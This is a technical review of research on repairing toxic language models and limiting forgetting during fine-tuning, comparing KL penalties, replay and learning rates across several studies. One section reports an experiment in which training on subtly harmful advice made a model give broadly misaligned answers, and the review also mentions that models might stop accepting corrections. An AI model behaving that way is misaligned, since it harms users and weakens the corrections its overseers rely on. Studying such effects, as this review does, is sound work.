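Adding a KL penalty to DAPT lowered perplexity on all three models. It also lowered average toxicity, but only because of the larger GPT-2, where toxicity was 5.2 with the penalty and 39.7 without it. On the other two models, toxicity was higher with the penalty.

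Adding the penalty to IRepair lowered toxicity on every model but did little to improve WikiText-2 perplexity. On GPT-2 812M, perplexity was higher with the penalty, at 22.4 against 20.9. Imtiaz and colleagues had used the added protection to train at a higher learning rate, which made the repair stronger rather than gentler.

Imtiaz and colleagues write that both versions of IRepair beat every other method on every model, but in their own table, DAPT with the penalty left less toxicity on GPT-2 1.61B than IRepair without it. They acknowledge another exception on GPT-Neo, where DAPT with the penalty had the lowest WikiText-2 perplexity of the repaired models and DPO had the lowest LAMBADA perplexity, at 26.4 against 26.9 for IRepair with the penalty.

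They divided toxicity by perplexity, treating a lower result as better, to show that IRepair still struck the better balance on GPT-Neo. This measure is flawed because higher perplexity lowers the ratio. A ruined model with a toxicity of 5 and a perplexity of 1,000 would score 0.005, far better than the 0.30 of IRepair with the penalty. The individual figures support their conclusion better. DAPT with the penalty kept perplexity low on GPT-Neo but barely reduced toxicity. DPO left more than twice as much toxicity as either version of IRepair, and it did slightly better on LAMBADA but slightly worse on WikiText-2.

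### Changing the choice of block

To test whether the choice of block mattered, Imtiaz and colleagues tried two variants. One used 2,000 toxic examples to choose the most sensitive block once, then trained only that block. The other chose the least sensitive block at every step. Each cell below gives toxicity without the penalty and then with it.

| Block trained | GPT-2 812M | GPT-2 1.61B | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
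|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired) | 41.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen at every step | 7.7 / 5.1 | 10.7 / 4.7 | 5.7 / 4.9 |
| Most sensitive, chosen once | 45.5 / 39.0 | 37.4 / 4.3 | 39.7 / 40.6 |
| Least sensitive, chosen at every step | 36.8 / 42.1 | 47.6 / 47.3 | 38.8 / 40.9 |

Training the least sensitive block barely reduced toxicity, so the choice of block matters. Training the same sensitive block throughout failed in five of six runs, and once left the model more toxic than before. Perplexity did not reflect these failures. On GPT-2 812M, it was 20.8 after the failed repair with a fixed block and 20.9 after the successful repair with IRepair.

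Training a fixed block succeeded only on GPT-2 1.61B with the penalty, where toxicity fell to 4.3, slightly below IRepair's 4.7. Imtiaz and colleagues attribute this to how their sensitivity scores were spread over the blocks. The top block in that model scored about 28 per cent higher than the second-highest, compared with 8 per cent in the smaller GPT-2 and 6.5 per cent in GPT-Neo, so a repair confined to the top block would miss more of the problem in those two models. However, training the same block of GPT-2 1.61B without the penalty left toxicity at 37.4. The scores were equally concentrated in both runs, so their concentration can't be the whole explanation. The two IRepair methods also had different learning rates, which may have made the difference.

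The experiment has no variant that picks a random block at each step. IRepair differs from the fixed variant both in following the sensitivity scores and in spreading the training over several blocks. If random choice worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from spreading the training, and the scores would only need to rule out the blocks that contribute least. Without that control, the results are stronger evidence for changing blocks during training than for the idea that IRepair finds the source of the toxicity.

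The abstract reports that the error density of the top 20 per cent of layers is 773 per cent higher than that of the remaining 80 per cent. In the body of the paper, the figure is 121 per cent for GPT-2 812M, 245 per cent for GPT-2 1.61B and 1,138 per cent for GPT-Neo, which gives a mean of 501 per cent and a median of 245 per cent. An earlier version by Imtiaz and colleagues has the same mismatch, and neither version explains where 773 comes from.

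Even the correct mean would describe the three models badly, because GPT-Neo accounts for most of it. Error density here is the average sensitivity score of a group of blocks, so it measures the size of gradients on toxic text, not the number of errors. GPT-Neo had by far the most concentrated scores, yet training only its top block achieved almost nothing.

### Computing cost

IRepair must process the toxic batch before it can choose a block, and the penalty adds two more passes over ordinary text, one with the repaired model and one with the reference model. The table shows averages over the three models, taken from the earlier version of the paper.

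| Method | Total arithmetic (DAPT = 1) | Training steps | GPU time (minutes) | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 1.0 | 6,992 | 60 | 20.7 |
| DAPT + KL | 1.6 | 3,467 | 31 | 24.5 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 2,183 | 17 | 26.1 |
| IRepair | 1.7 | 4,975 | 25 | 19.3 |
| IRepair + KL | 3.6 | 4,383 | 33 | 22.7 |

The best repair needed 3.6 times as much arithmetic as DAPT but took only about half an hour of GPU time, so the extra arithmetic is not a serious objection at this scale. IRepair without the penalty used the least memory because it stores gradients for only one block when it trains. DAPT's long average time comes mostly from GPT-2 1.61B, on which it ran for over two hours. Imtiaz and colleagues suggest that IRepair used the GPU more fully, which would explain why it did more arithmetic in less time.

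### Learning rates, stopping times and a single seed

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and arrived at very different values:

| Method | Learning rate | Relative to DAPT |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 0.000001 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.000001 | 1 |
| DAPT + KL | 0.000005 | 5 |
| IRepair | 0.00002 | 20 |
| IRepair + KL | 0.00005 | 50 |

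Separate tuning is reasonable, since a learning rate that suits one block may severely damage a model when applied to all its weights. Imtiaz and colleagues argue that tolerance of high rates is one of IRepair's strengths. But they found that, for any method, a higher rate generally repairs more and damages more. Each method therefore has a range of possible outcomes, from weak repair with little damage to strong repair with more damage, and their table shows only one outcome per method. A firmer comparison would run every method at several rates and compare the remaining toxicity at equal perplexity.

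The penalty's effect is hard to estimate for the same reason. DAPT with the penalty trained at five times the rate of DAPT alone, so the difference between them reflects both changes. The penalised model had lower perplexity despite the higher rate, which suggests that the penalty did protect it, but how much it would have protected the model at an equal rate is unknown.

Training length also varied widely between the methods. Each run stopped once the loss on 64 held-out examples had not improved for a while, and with so few examples the stopping point depends partly on chance. One pass through the repair data takes about 6,100 steps at four pairs per step. DAPT ran for 11,775 steps on GPT-2 1.61B, nearly two passes, while DAPT with the penalty stopped after 1,700 steps on GPT-Neo, just over a quarter of a pass. This early stop may be why it left so much toxicity in that model.

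Every run used the same random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples, among other things. Another order might have given a different result. Imtiaz and colleagues take the small standard error of IRepair with the penalty as a sign of stability, but that error measures the variation between three models, each repaired once. It does not measure how much a second repair of the same model would differ from the first.

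The learning rates were tuned on 50 toxic prompts and part of the WikiText-2 test articles, so some of the test material influenced them. All five methods had this advantage, which is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those between DAPT and IRepair.

A larger limitation is that perplexity was the only measure of what the models lost. It would barely change if a model could no longer do arithmetic or began to avoid harmless sentences about minorities. The comparison also could not show whether repair damages a model's ability to answer questions or accept corrections, because the newest model dates from 2021 and none had learned to do either.

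### A repetition with several seeds

Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, repeated the comparison while studying which repair examples are worth keeping. They used the same repair data, five methods and three models, added a fourth model, Pythia, with 2.8 billion weights, and ran the repairs with several seeds. The table gives average toxicity after training on the full data, with the standard deviation between runs. The two entries without a standard deviation were calculated from the relative scores in their results.

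| Method | GPT-2 812M | GPT-2 1.61B | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.9 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
| DAPT | 28.2 ± 9.0 | 12.8 ± 6.8 | 32.1 ± 11.1 | 33.8 ± 3.1 |
| DAPT + KL | 30.9 ± 16.6 | 14.9 ± 12.2 | 32.0 ± 13.2 | 35.9 ± 4.2 |
| DPO | 30.6 ± 5.2 | 27.0 ± 7.6 | 23.5 ± 8.5 | 12.2 ± 5.3 |
| IRepair | 19.2 ± 7.4 | 15.3 ± 3.5 | 20.8 ± 12.2 | 18.8 ± 8.9 |
| IRepair + KL | 14.8 | 10.5 ± 2.2 | 10.5 | 24.1 ± 11.2 |

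IRepair with the penalty again left the least toxicity in the three original models. Its average reduction there was 72 per cent instead of 89, and DPO's was 36 per cent instead of 62. But on Pythia, DPO removed over two thirds of the toxicity, while IRepair with the penalty removed less than two fifths. The two repaired Pythia models had similar perplexities, totalling 41.0 over both test sets for DPO and 39.8 for IRepair with the penalty.

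The standard deviation between runs is 12 or 16 points on a starting toxicity of about 40, so one run may remove most of the toxicity and the next hardly any. Results from a single seed can therefore be misleading. In the original comparison, which used one seed, DAPT worked well on the smaller GPT-2 (toxicity of 12.0) and badly on the larger one (39.7). Li and Wang's averages show the opposite pattern, with 28.2 for the smaller model and 12.8 for the larger.

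Part of this variation may come from the test, since Li and Wang scored toxicity on only 50 prompts. The original study had also tuned its methods on 50 prompts of the same kind, and the two sets may overlap. Neither study is precise enough to rank methods that differ by a few points.

The damage to perplexity was much more consistent. DAPT raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 56 per cent on GPT-Neo and 45 per cent on Pythia, compared with 26 and 19 per cent when the penalty was added. On GPT-2 1.61B, DAPT alone raised LAMBADA perplexity from 28.8 to 44.3, while DAPT with the penalty raised it to 34.5. Both studies therefore show that a KL penalty on ordinary text makes DAPT less damaging, but they provide no consistent evidence that it makes DAPT better at removing toxicity.

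Li and Wang also trained on half of the repair data, selected in six different ways. With DAPT, every selection reduced the damage on all four models. On GPT-2 1.61B, LAMBADA perplexity was between 37.4 and 38.8, compared with 44.3 with the full data. The choice of selection method mattered more for the repair itself. Toxicity was 10.8 when the examples were chosen to be as unlike each other as possible, and 26.9 when they were chosen at random. The standard deviations were between 5.5 and 14.6 points, so the exact ranking of the methods is doubtful, but training on less data is an easy way to lose less general ability.

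### Repairs of newer models

Later work has moved to newer models, but has not tested IRepair on them. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired GPT-2, two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. The fault was that the models produced toxic text in response to descriptions of people by gender and sex. The repair used 42 prompts, and the evaluation used 1,886 others. The repair set was small because the paper assumes that a developer who has just discovered a fault will have few examples of it.

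Their method edits the weights directly. It finds the position where a continuation turns toxic and tests which other tokens there would keep it harmless. It then changes the weights so that a harmless token outranks the toxic ones, and undoes the edit if the whole continuation becomes more toxic. One version edits the output layer under explicit constraints, such as keeping the top-ranked token unchanged on neutral prompts about weather or geography. The other edits feed-forward layers in the middle of the model and restricts the changes to directions that neutral text hardly uses.

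Across the five models, the two versions cut toxicity by 71 to 94 per cent and raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 0.1 to 20 per cent. Ordinary training of all the weights raised perplexity far more, multiplying it by 5 on GPT-2 and by about 300 on the larger Llama model. LoRA on the output layer raised perplexity by 21 to 188 per cent.

These failures of ordinary training are weak evidence about DAPT. Hsu and colleagues trained the models to make toxic text less likely rather than to make good text more likely, and a model can do that by getting worse at producing text in general. They added a loss on neutral prompts to preserve general ability. Their learning rates for full training were also 10 to 50 times the rate Imtiaz and colleagues chose for DAPT. A lower rate might have done less damage, but with 42 prompts it might also have repaired less.

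The larger Llama model, one of those that collapsed, lost 92 per cent of its toxicity while its perplexity rose from 14 to over 4,000. A model also produces less toxic text when it loses the ability to write sentences, so a low toxicity score is evidence of a successful repair only when another test shows that the model still works.

Hsu and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible for toxicity by switching off the feed-forward part of one layer at a time and measuring how far toxicity fell. In the smaller Llama model, toxicity fell most when the layer was two thirds of the way up the stack, and the edit to the middle layers worked better than the edit to the output layer. In the larger Qwen model, it fell most when the layer was just below the output, and the edit to the output layer worked better. Evidence from two models is only suggestive, but it counts against editing at the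 same depth in every model. It also suggests a possible weakness of IRepair, which never changes the output layer.

*RESCUE* (2026) reports benchmark tests for damage after localised repairs of wrong answers in models with about 8 billion weights. After five successive repairs, Qwen3-8B's average score on a set of general benchmarks had hardly changed, falling from 66.6 to 66.3 per cent. Its score fell by four points on one reasoning test and by three on a statistics test, but rose by two points on each of two other tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 73 to 76 per cent on school mathematics problems but fell from 48 to 42 per cent on harder, competition-style problems.

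## Benchmark scores before and after: penalties, replay and learning rate

Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a repaired model can still write programs or follow instructions. Riemer and colleagues tested such abilities directly, averaging scores on six standard benchmarks before and after brief supervised fine-tuning. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and instruction following.

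Riemer and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, which already follow instructions. In each run, they trained a model with LoRA on 1,000 examples of one writing task. The five tasks were simplifying a text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing a headline. They repeated every run with seven random seeds.

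### Forgetting after 1,000 examples

The table shows the average score on the six general tests, before and after plain training.

| Model size | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 31% |

The average loss was 15.4 points. After training, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest had before training. On the new tasks, the models gained an average of 2.5 points from a starting BERTScore of about 81. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the expected one. Even mediocre answers tend to score high, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

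Riemer and colleagues then added a KL penalty on the new task's prompts, replay of public web text, or both. In the table, replay means one passage of web text for each training example. The figures are averages over the four model sizes, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| KL coefficient | No replay: general points lost | No replay: task points gained | Replay: general points lost | Replay: task points gained |
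|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The strongest penalty stopped the forgetting but also most of the learning. The weakest penalty, combined with replay, kept the whole gain on the new task and cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8. Using three passages of web text per example instead of one cut forgetting further, to 2.0 points, and seven passages did no better.

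Replay alone never brought forgetting much below 5 points, however much web text Riemer and colleagues added. One likely reason is that web pages contain few instructions followed by answers, so replaying them does little to preserve instruction following. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text the model had written itself, but couldn't make it varied enough to help much. Imtiaz and colleagues had used such text successfully in the toxicity study, though for a KL penalty rather than for replay.

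One passage of replay per example roughly doubles the computation needed for training. With LoRA, the program can get the reference model's probabilities for the penalty by switching off the added matrices, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory. This requires a second pass through the model, because the added matrices change the activations that every later layer receives, though Riemer and colleagues describe the extra computation as small.

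In a repair, removing the fault corresponds to the task gain. A developer who chose a coefficient of 0.1 because it preserved every benchmark score might find that most of the fault also remained.

### Why LoRA did not protect the models

The matrices trained with LoRA had less than 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model itself, but an addition this small can still change the model's replies to almost every prompt.

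In the simplest version of LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million. For an input *x*, the addition changes the output by *u* multiplied by the dot product of *v* and *x*, so any input with a component along *v* shifts the output along *u*. If almost all chat prompts share such a component, training on headlines will also change the replies to questions about chemistry.

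Riemer and colleagues used 32 such pairs of vectors for each matrix. This limits how many independent directions the output can move in, but not how far it moves or how many prompts are affected.

### Do larger models forget more?

Larger models forgot more in this experiment, even as a share of their starting scores. Riemer and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that larger models forget less. They suggest that larger models may forget less than smaller ones during long training on large datasets, but more during short fine-tuning. Figures from Luo and colleagues, who also studied fine-tuning, weakly suggest the same pattern.

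The learning rate is another possible explanation. Riemer and colleagues chose it in trial runs on the model with 3 billion weights and then used it at every size. If larger models need a lower rate, the rate was too high for the larger models in this study, and size itself may not be the cause.

In older results from OpenAI, the effect of model size depended on the training method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models of three sizes to follow instructions. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.2 points for the smallest model, 8.4 for the middle one and 3.9 for the largest. After reinforcement learning, the losses were 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points, so the largest model lost the most. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a larger model will be either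 more or less robust.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues trained the models known as InstructGPT in three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers for supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning made highly rated answers more likely, with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed.

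People much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, but scores on several public tests fell, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They worried that a large loss would tempt developers to use models that were more capable but less well behaved.

Their best remedy was replay. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in updates that raised the likelihood of text from GPT-3's original training data. The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights. The prompt included a few solved examples in every row except the last.

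| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no solved examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

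Replay recovered most of the model's losses in the first four rows and did not lower its human ratings. It recovered much less on DROP without solved examples, where the score stayed 12 points below GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the replay. On the smallest model, they removed the replay and raised the KL coefficient step by step to 2.0, 100 times its default. The scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the preference model rated the model's answers much lower.

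This seems to conflict with the results of Riemer and colleagues, in which a penalty alone prevented more forgetting than replay alone. But the experiments differ in ways that could matter. InstructGPT's penalty was part of the reward for sampled answers, while Riemer and colleagues added theirs directly to the training loss. InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 sampled answers, compared with 1,000 examples in the other experiment. Its replay data also came from GPT-3's training data, which was probably a better match than a public substitute. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the evidence doesn't show that either remedy is better in general. Combining them has worked well in both settings.

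Ouyang and colleagues used eight pieces of original training text for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. When they used four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting its original training text. Replay also made training more stable. Without it, the two smaller models failed to train at learning rates above about 0.000008.

### What developers have done since

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular constraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026, and lists replay of pretraining text among the additional tools. Lambert also notes that many other constraints were used in one generation of models and were dropped in the next. Some developers who use DPO add the ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred answers, because training could otherwise make those answers less likely in absolute terms.

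Riemer and colleagues write that developers seldom use a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning, and argue that they should. Replay is more common, but someone repairing an openly available model rarely has the data that taught it to follow instructions. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) tried to reconstruct such data. They estimated what kinds of instructions the model had trained on, had several models write answers to similar ones, filtered the results and mixed them with the new data. This preserved general ability better than mixing in public instruction datasets. Their method also addresses the likely weakness of replaying web pages.

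### Tests against emergent misalignment

Benchmarks of ability can't show whether training has changed how a model behaves. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether penalties and replay could stop training on a narrow topic from causing bad behaviour more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked it general questions, and another model judged the replies.

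The defences included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations, and replay of ordinary instructions and answers, which made up 5 per cent of the training data. A refined version of replay selected which examples to include. Each figure in the table is the percentage of replies, averaged over the four datasets, with a single run for each.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, questions like the training data |
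|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Replay, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Replay, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The last column shows how much of the narrow behaviour the model learned. A defence that stops a model from learning to give bad legal advice might also stop it from learning something useful. The KL penalty nearly eliminated the general misalignment but also roughly halved the narrow learning. Replay reduced general misalignment about as well without affecting the narrow learning.

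Tuning the penalty didn't remove the trade-off. With the medical data, a coefficient of 0.03 left the narrow learning intact, but 10 per cent of general replies were still misaligned. A coefficient of 0.3 eliminated general misalignment but also nearly all the narrow learning.

The activation penalty had no visible effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1. It didn't slow the narrow learning either, so it was probably too weak to constrain the model. The result is therefore poor evidence against penalties of this kind.

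Adding more random replay reduced misalignment further but often made the model less coherent. To select better examples, Kaczér and colleagues chose answers that an aligned model predicted much better than several deliberately misaligned models did. Many of these answers were refusals, and training on them made the model reply incoherently to general questions, so they left refusals out of the final version.

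The reference model here was well behaved, unlike the one in a repair, so the KL penalty results may not apply there. The replay results are easier to apply, provided the replayed answers don't contain the fault.

### When a harmless task departs from old habits

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless tasks. One was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Before training, the model got at most 1 per cent of these problems right. After plain training it got 30 to 38 per cent right, depending on the swap, but with the KL penalty it did no better than before training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their normal meanings.

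The penalty also did no harm when the model learned to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The score rose from 0 to 41.6 per cent with plain training and to 44.6 per cent with the penalty. In a third task, reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 to 91 per cent without the penalty and to 88 per cent with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy fell from 66 to 61 per cent.

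The difference between algebra and Faroese probably comes from how unlikely the desired answers were at the start. Suppose the training loss for a single token is its negative log-likelihood plus 0.1 times the KL penalty. If the reference model gave the desired token a probability of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the new model gives it 0.9996. If the reference model gave it one in a million, the loss is lowest at about 0.69, and the new model would get three such tokens in a row right only about a third of the time. In the algebra task, the reference model gave almost all the probability to an answer that contradicted the desired one. The Faroese answers were phrases the model could copy from the passage. The calculation predicts poor learning of the algebra rather than none, so it can't be the whole explanation.

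A moderate penalty should still allow the repair of a model that is already polite most of the time, but it could prevent the repair of one that almost never contradicts a user.

### Learning rate as a constraint

A developer can also limit change by lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller and adds nothing to the loss. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on three models with 3 or 4 billion weights, trained to calculate medical scores from patients' notes. The researchers compared two learning rates and several other remedies. The general score is the average of tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

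| Method | Rate 0.000001: medical | Rate 0.000001: general | Rate 0.000005: medical | Rate 0.000005: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Less weight on unlikely tokens | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

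With plain fine-tuning, the higher learning rate raised the medical score by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. No other remedy made as much difference to general ability while lowering the medical score so little. Lin and colleagues observe that many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from studies that used rates of 0.000005 or more, and that some of the damage may therefore have been avoidable.

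LoRA scored 12.41 on the general tests at both learning rates on Gemma3-4B, one of the three models. An identical score from two runs suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring rather than forgetting. On the other two models, at the higher rate, LoRA preserved general ability far better than plain fine-tuning but learned less than half as much of the medical task. Riemer and colleagues trained LoRA at a rate 20 to 100 times higher, and their models forgot a great deal. LoRA may have seemed safe in this comparison mainly because it had trained very little.

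Lin and colleagues proposed the last method in the table. It multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability raised to a power, which reduces the influence of low-probability tokens. These tend to cause the largest weight changes. This could be a drawback for a repair, because those tokens may express the correction, such as "wrong" in "That is wrong".

Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit of k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ on the loss of general performance for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, where λ is the step size and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit still allows some loss even when steps are very small.

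### Why smaller steps forget less

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights on conversations with an assistant, using different learning rates. When compared at the same training loss, the models trained at lower rates scored higher on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had changed less. This ruled out the explanation that models trained at lower rates forget less simply because they have learned less.

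The two-mode analysis can't account for this result, because in that analysis the loss on new answers determines the share of old behaviour, whatever the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found an explanation by measuring the model's representations and loss along individual training steps. As a step gets longer, the representations change roughly in proportion, but the loss falls more and more slowly.

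Suppose a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.09 and a step of length 4 lowers it by 0.24. Lowering the loss by 0.72 then takes eight short steps, with a total length of 8, or three long steps, with a total length of 12. The long steps therefore change the model 50% more for the same reduction in loss.

The safe learning rate for fine-tuning also depends on how the model was first trained. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that this makes a model more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and that models forget more when fine-tuned from these later versions. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, forgetting stayed roughly level through most of pretraining and jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Most finished models have had their rate lowered this way, so a fine-tuning rate that was safe for an unfinished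 version may be too high for the released one. The evidence that lowering the rate causes the extra forgetting is that the two coincide, and Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved the link.

They measured loss on the training data, not performance on new examples, so their results can't show how low the rate can go before training stops working. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that lowering the rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) found that explicitly limiting how far the model's outputs move preserved more general ability than a low rate did, with similar performance on the new task. A low rate is a sensible first step because it is simple and adds no term to the loss, but it doesn't make a penalty or replay unnecessary.

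### Stopping early

Shorter training also limits changes in benchmark scores. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their smallest InstructGPT model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even with replay.

However, much of the damage can happen before a developer would think of stopping. Rofin and colleagues found that representations changed fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, and that most of the difference between high and low learning rates also appeared early. Stopping halfway may therefore prevent much less than half of the change.

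*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a learning rate schedule to limit forgetting. It shows that the forgetting caused by one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss on that batch. The schedule divides the rate by the square root of the loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. The rate is lowest at the start, when the model is furthest from the desired answers.

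### What benchmark averages miss

A small average loss can hide a large loss in one subject. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems lowered its scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of 14 subject areas, by an average of 2.7 per cent. Scores fell by 12.0 per cent in engineering and 5.7 per cent in physics, but by only 0.3 per cent in history and 0.1 per cent in business. Engineering also had the largest fall, 9.8 per cent, in a Qwen model trained on the same data. This pattern would be hard to guess from the training data.

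A lower score doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest InstructGPT model's score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt contained no solved examples. With examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9, slightly higher than GPT-3. The model could still do the task but no longer answered in the expected way by default. This loss still affects anyone who uses the model without examples, but a developer might be able to fix it with a better prompt instead of more training.

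Most benchmarks test one ability at a time, while users often need several at once. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) studied requests that need both a newly trained skill and an older general one. They showed the original model the fine-tuned model's answer before it wrote its own, and this sometimes solved requests that both models failed alone. Testing the two skills separately could miss such failures, because each model could score well on one skill even if neither can combine them.

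Some changes in behaviour don't show up in these scores. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and suspected that their contractors had rewarded caution. The six tests that Riemer and colleagues used score the response to a single question or task. None includes a user who objects to an answer, so a model that had stopped accepting valid corrections could score as well as before.

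## Experiments on where the training answers come from

Penalties, replay and low learning rates limit how much training on a given set of answers changes a model. A developer can also change the answers. Several studies suggest that a model forgets little, even without a penalty, when it trains on answers it might have given anyway, and much more when the answers come from a person or another model. If so, two equally correct sets of answers could cause very different amounts of forgetting.

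### Equal skill, unequal forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For SFT, larger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry answers, and the researchers kept only answers with the correct result. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and they applied no KL penalty.

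Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models at different settings to compare how well reinforcement learning and SFT preserved old abilities at the same level of skill on the new task. Scores on six benchmarks of old abilities hardly moved as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but fell under SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. SFT on chemistry had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

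The researchers compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, to look for changes deeper than answer format. For models with about the same skill on the new task, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, on a scale where 1 means no change.

The learning rates for SFT ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009, all above the rate at which Lin and colleagues saw severe forgetting. Lower rates might have narrowed the gap. The reinforcement learning runs used similar rates and caused little forgetting, but the same rate can produce changes of different sizes under the two methods.

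### Digits with several right labels

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. A three-layer network had to label a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing together, using 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

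Each digit had several correct labels, so the experimenters could change the training answers without making them wrong. One SFT set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label with the same parity as the digit.

All three training sets contain only correct labels, but they differ in KL(labels‖reference). If the network starts by giving each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2, the KL is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for the set that always uses one label, ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 for the set that uses two equally, and 0 for the set that uses all five equally.

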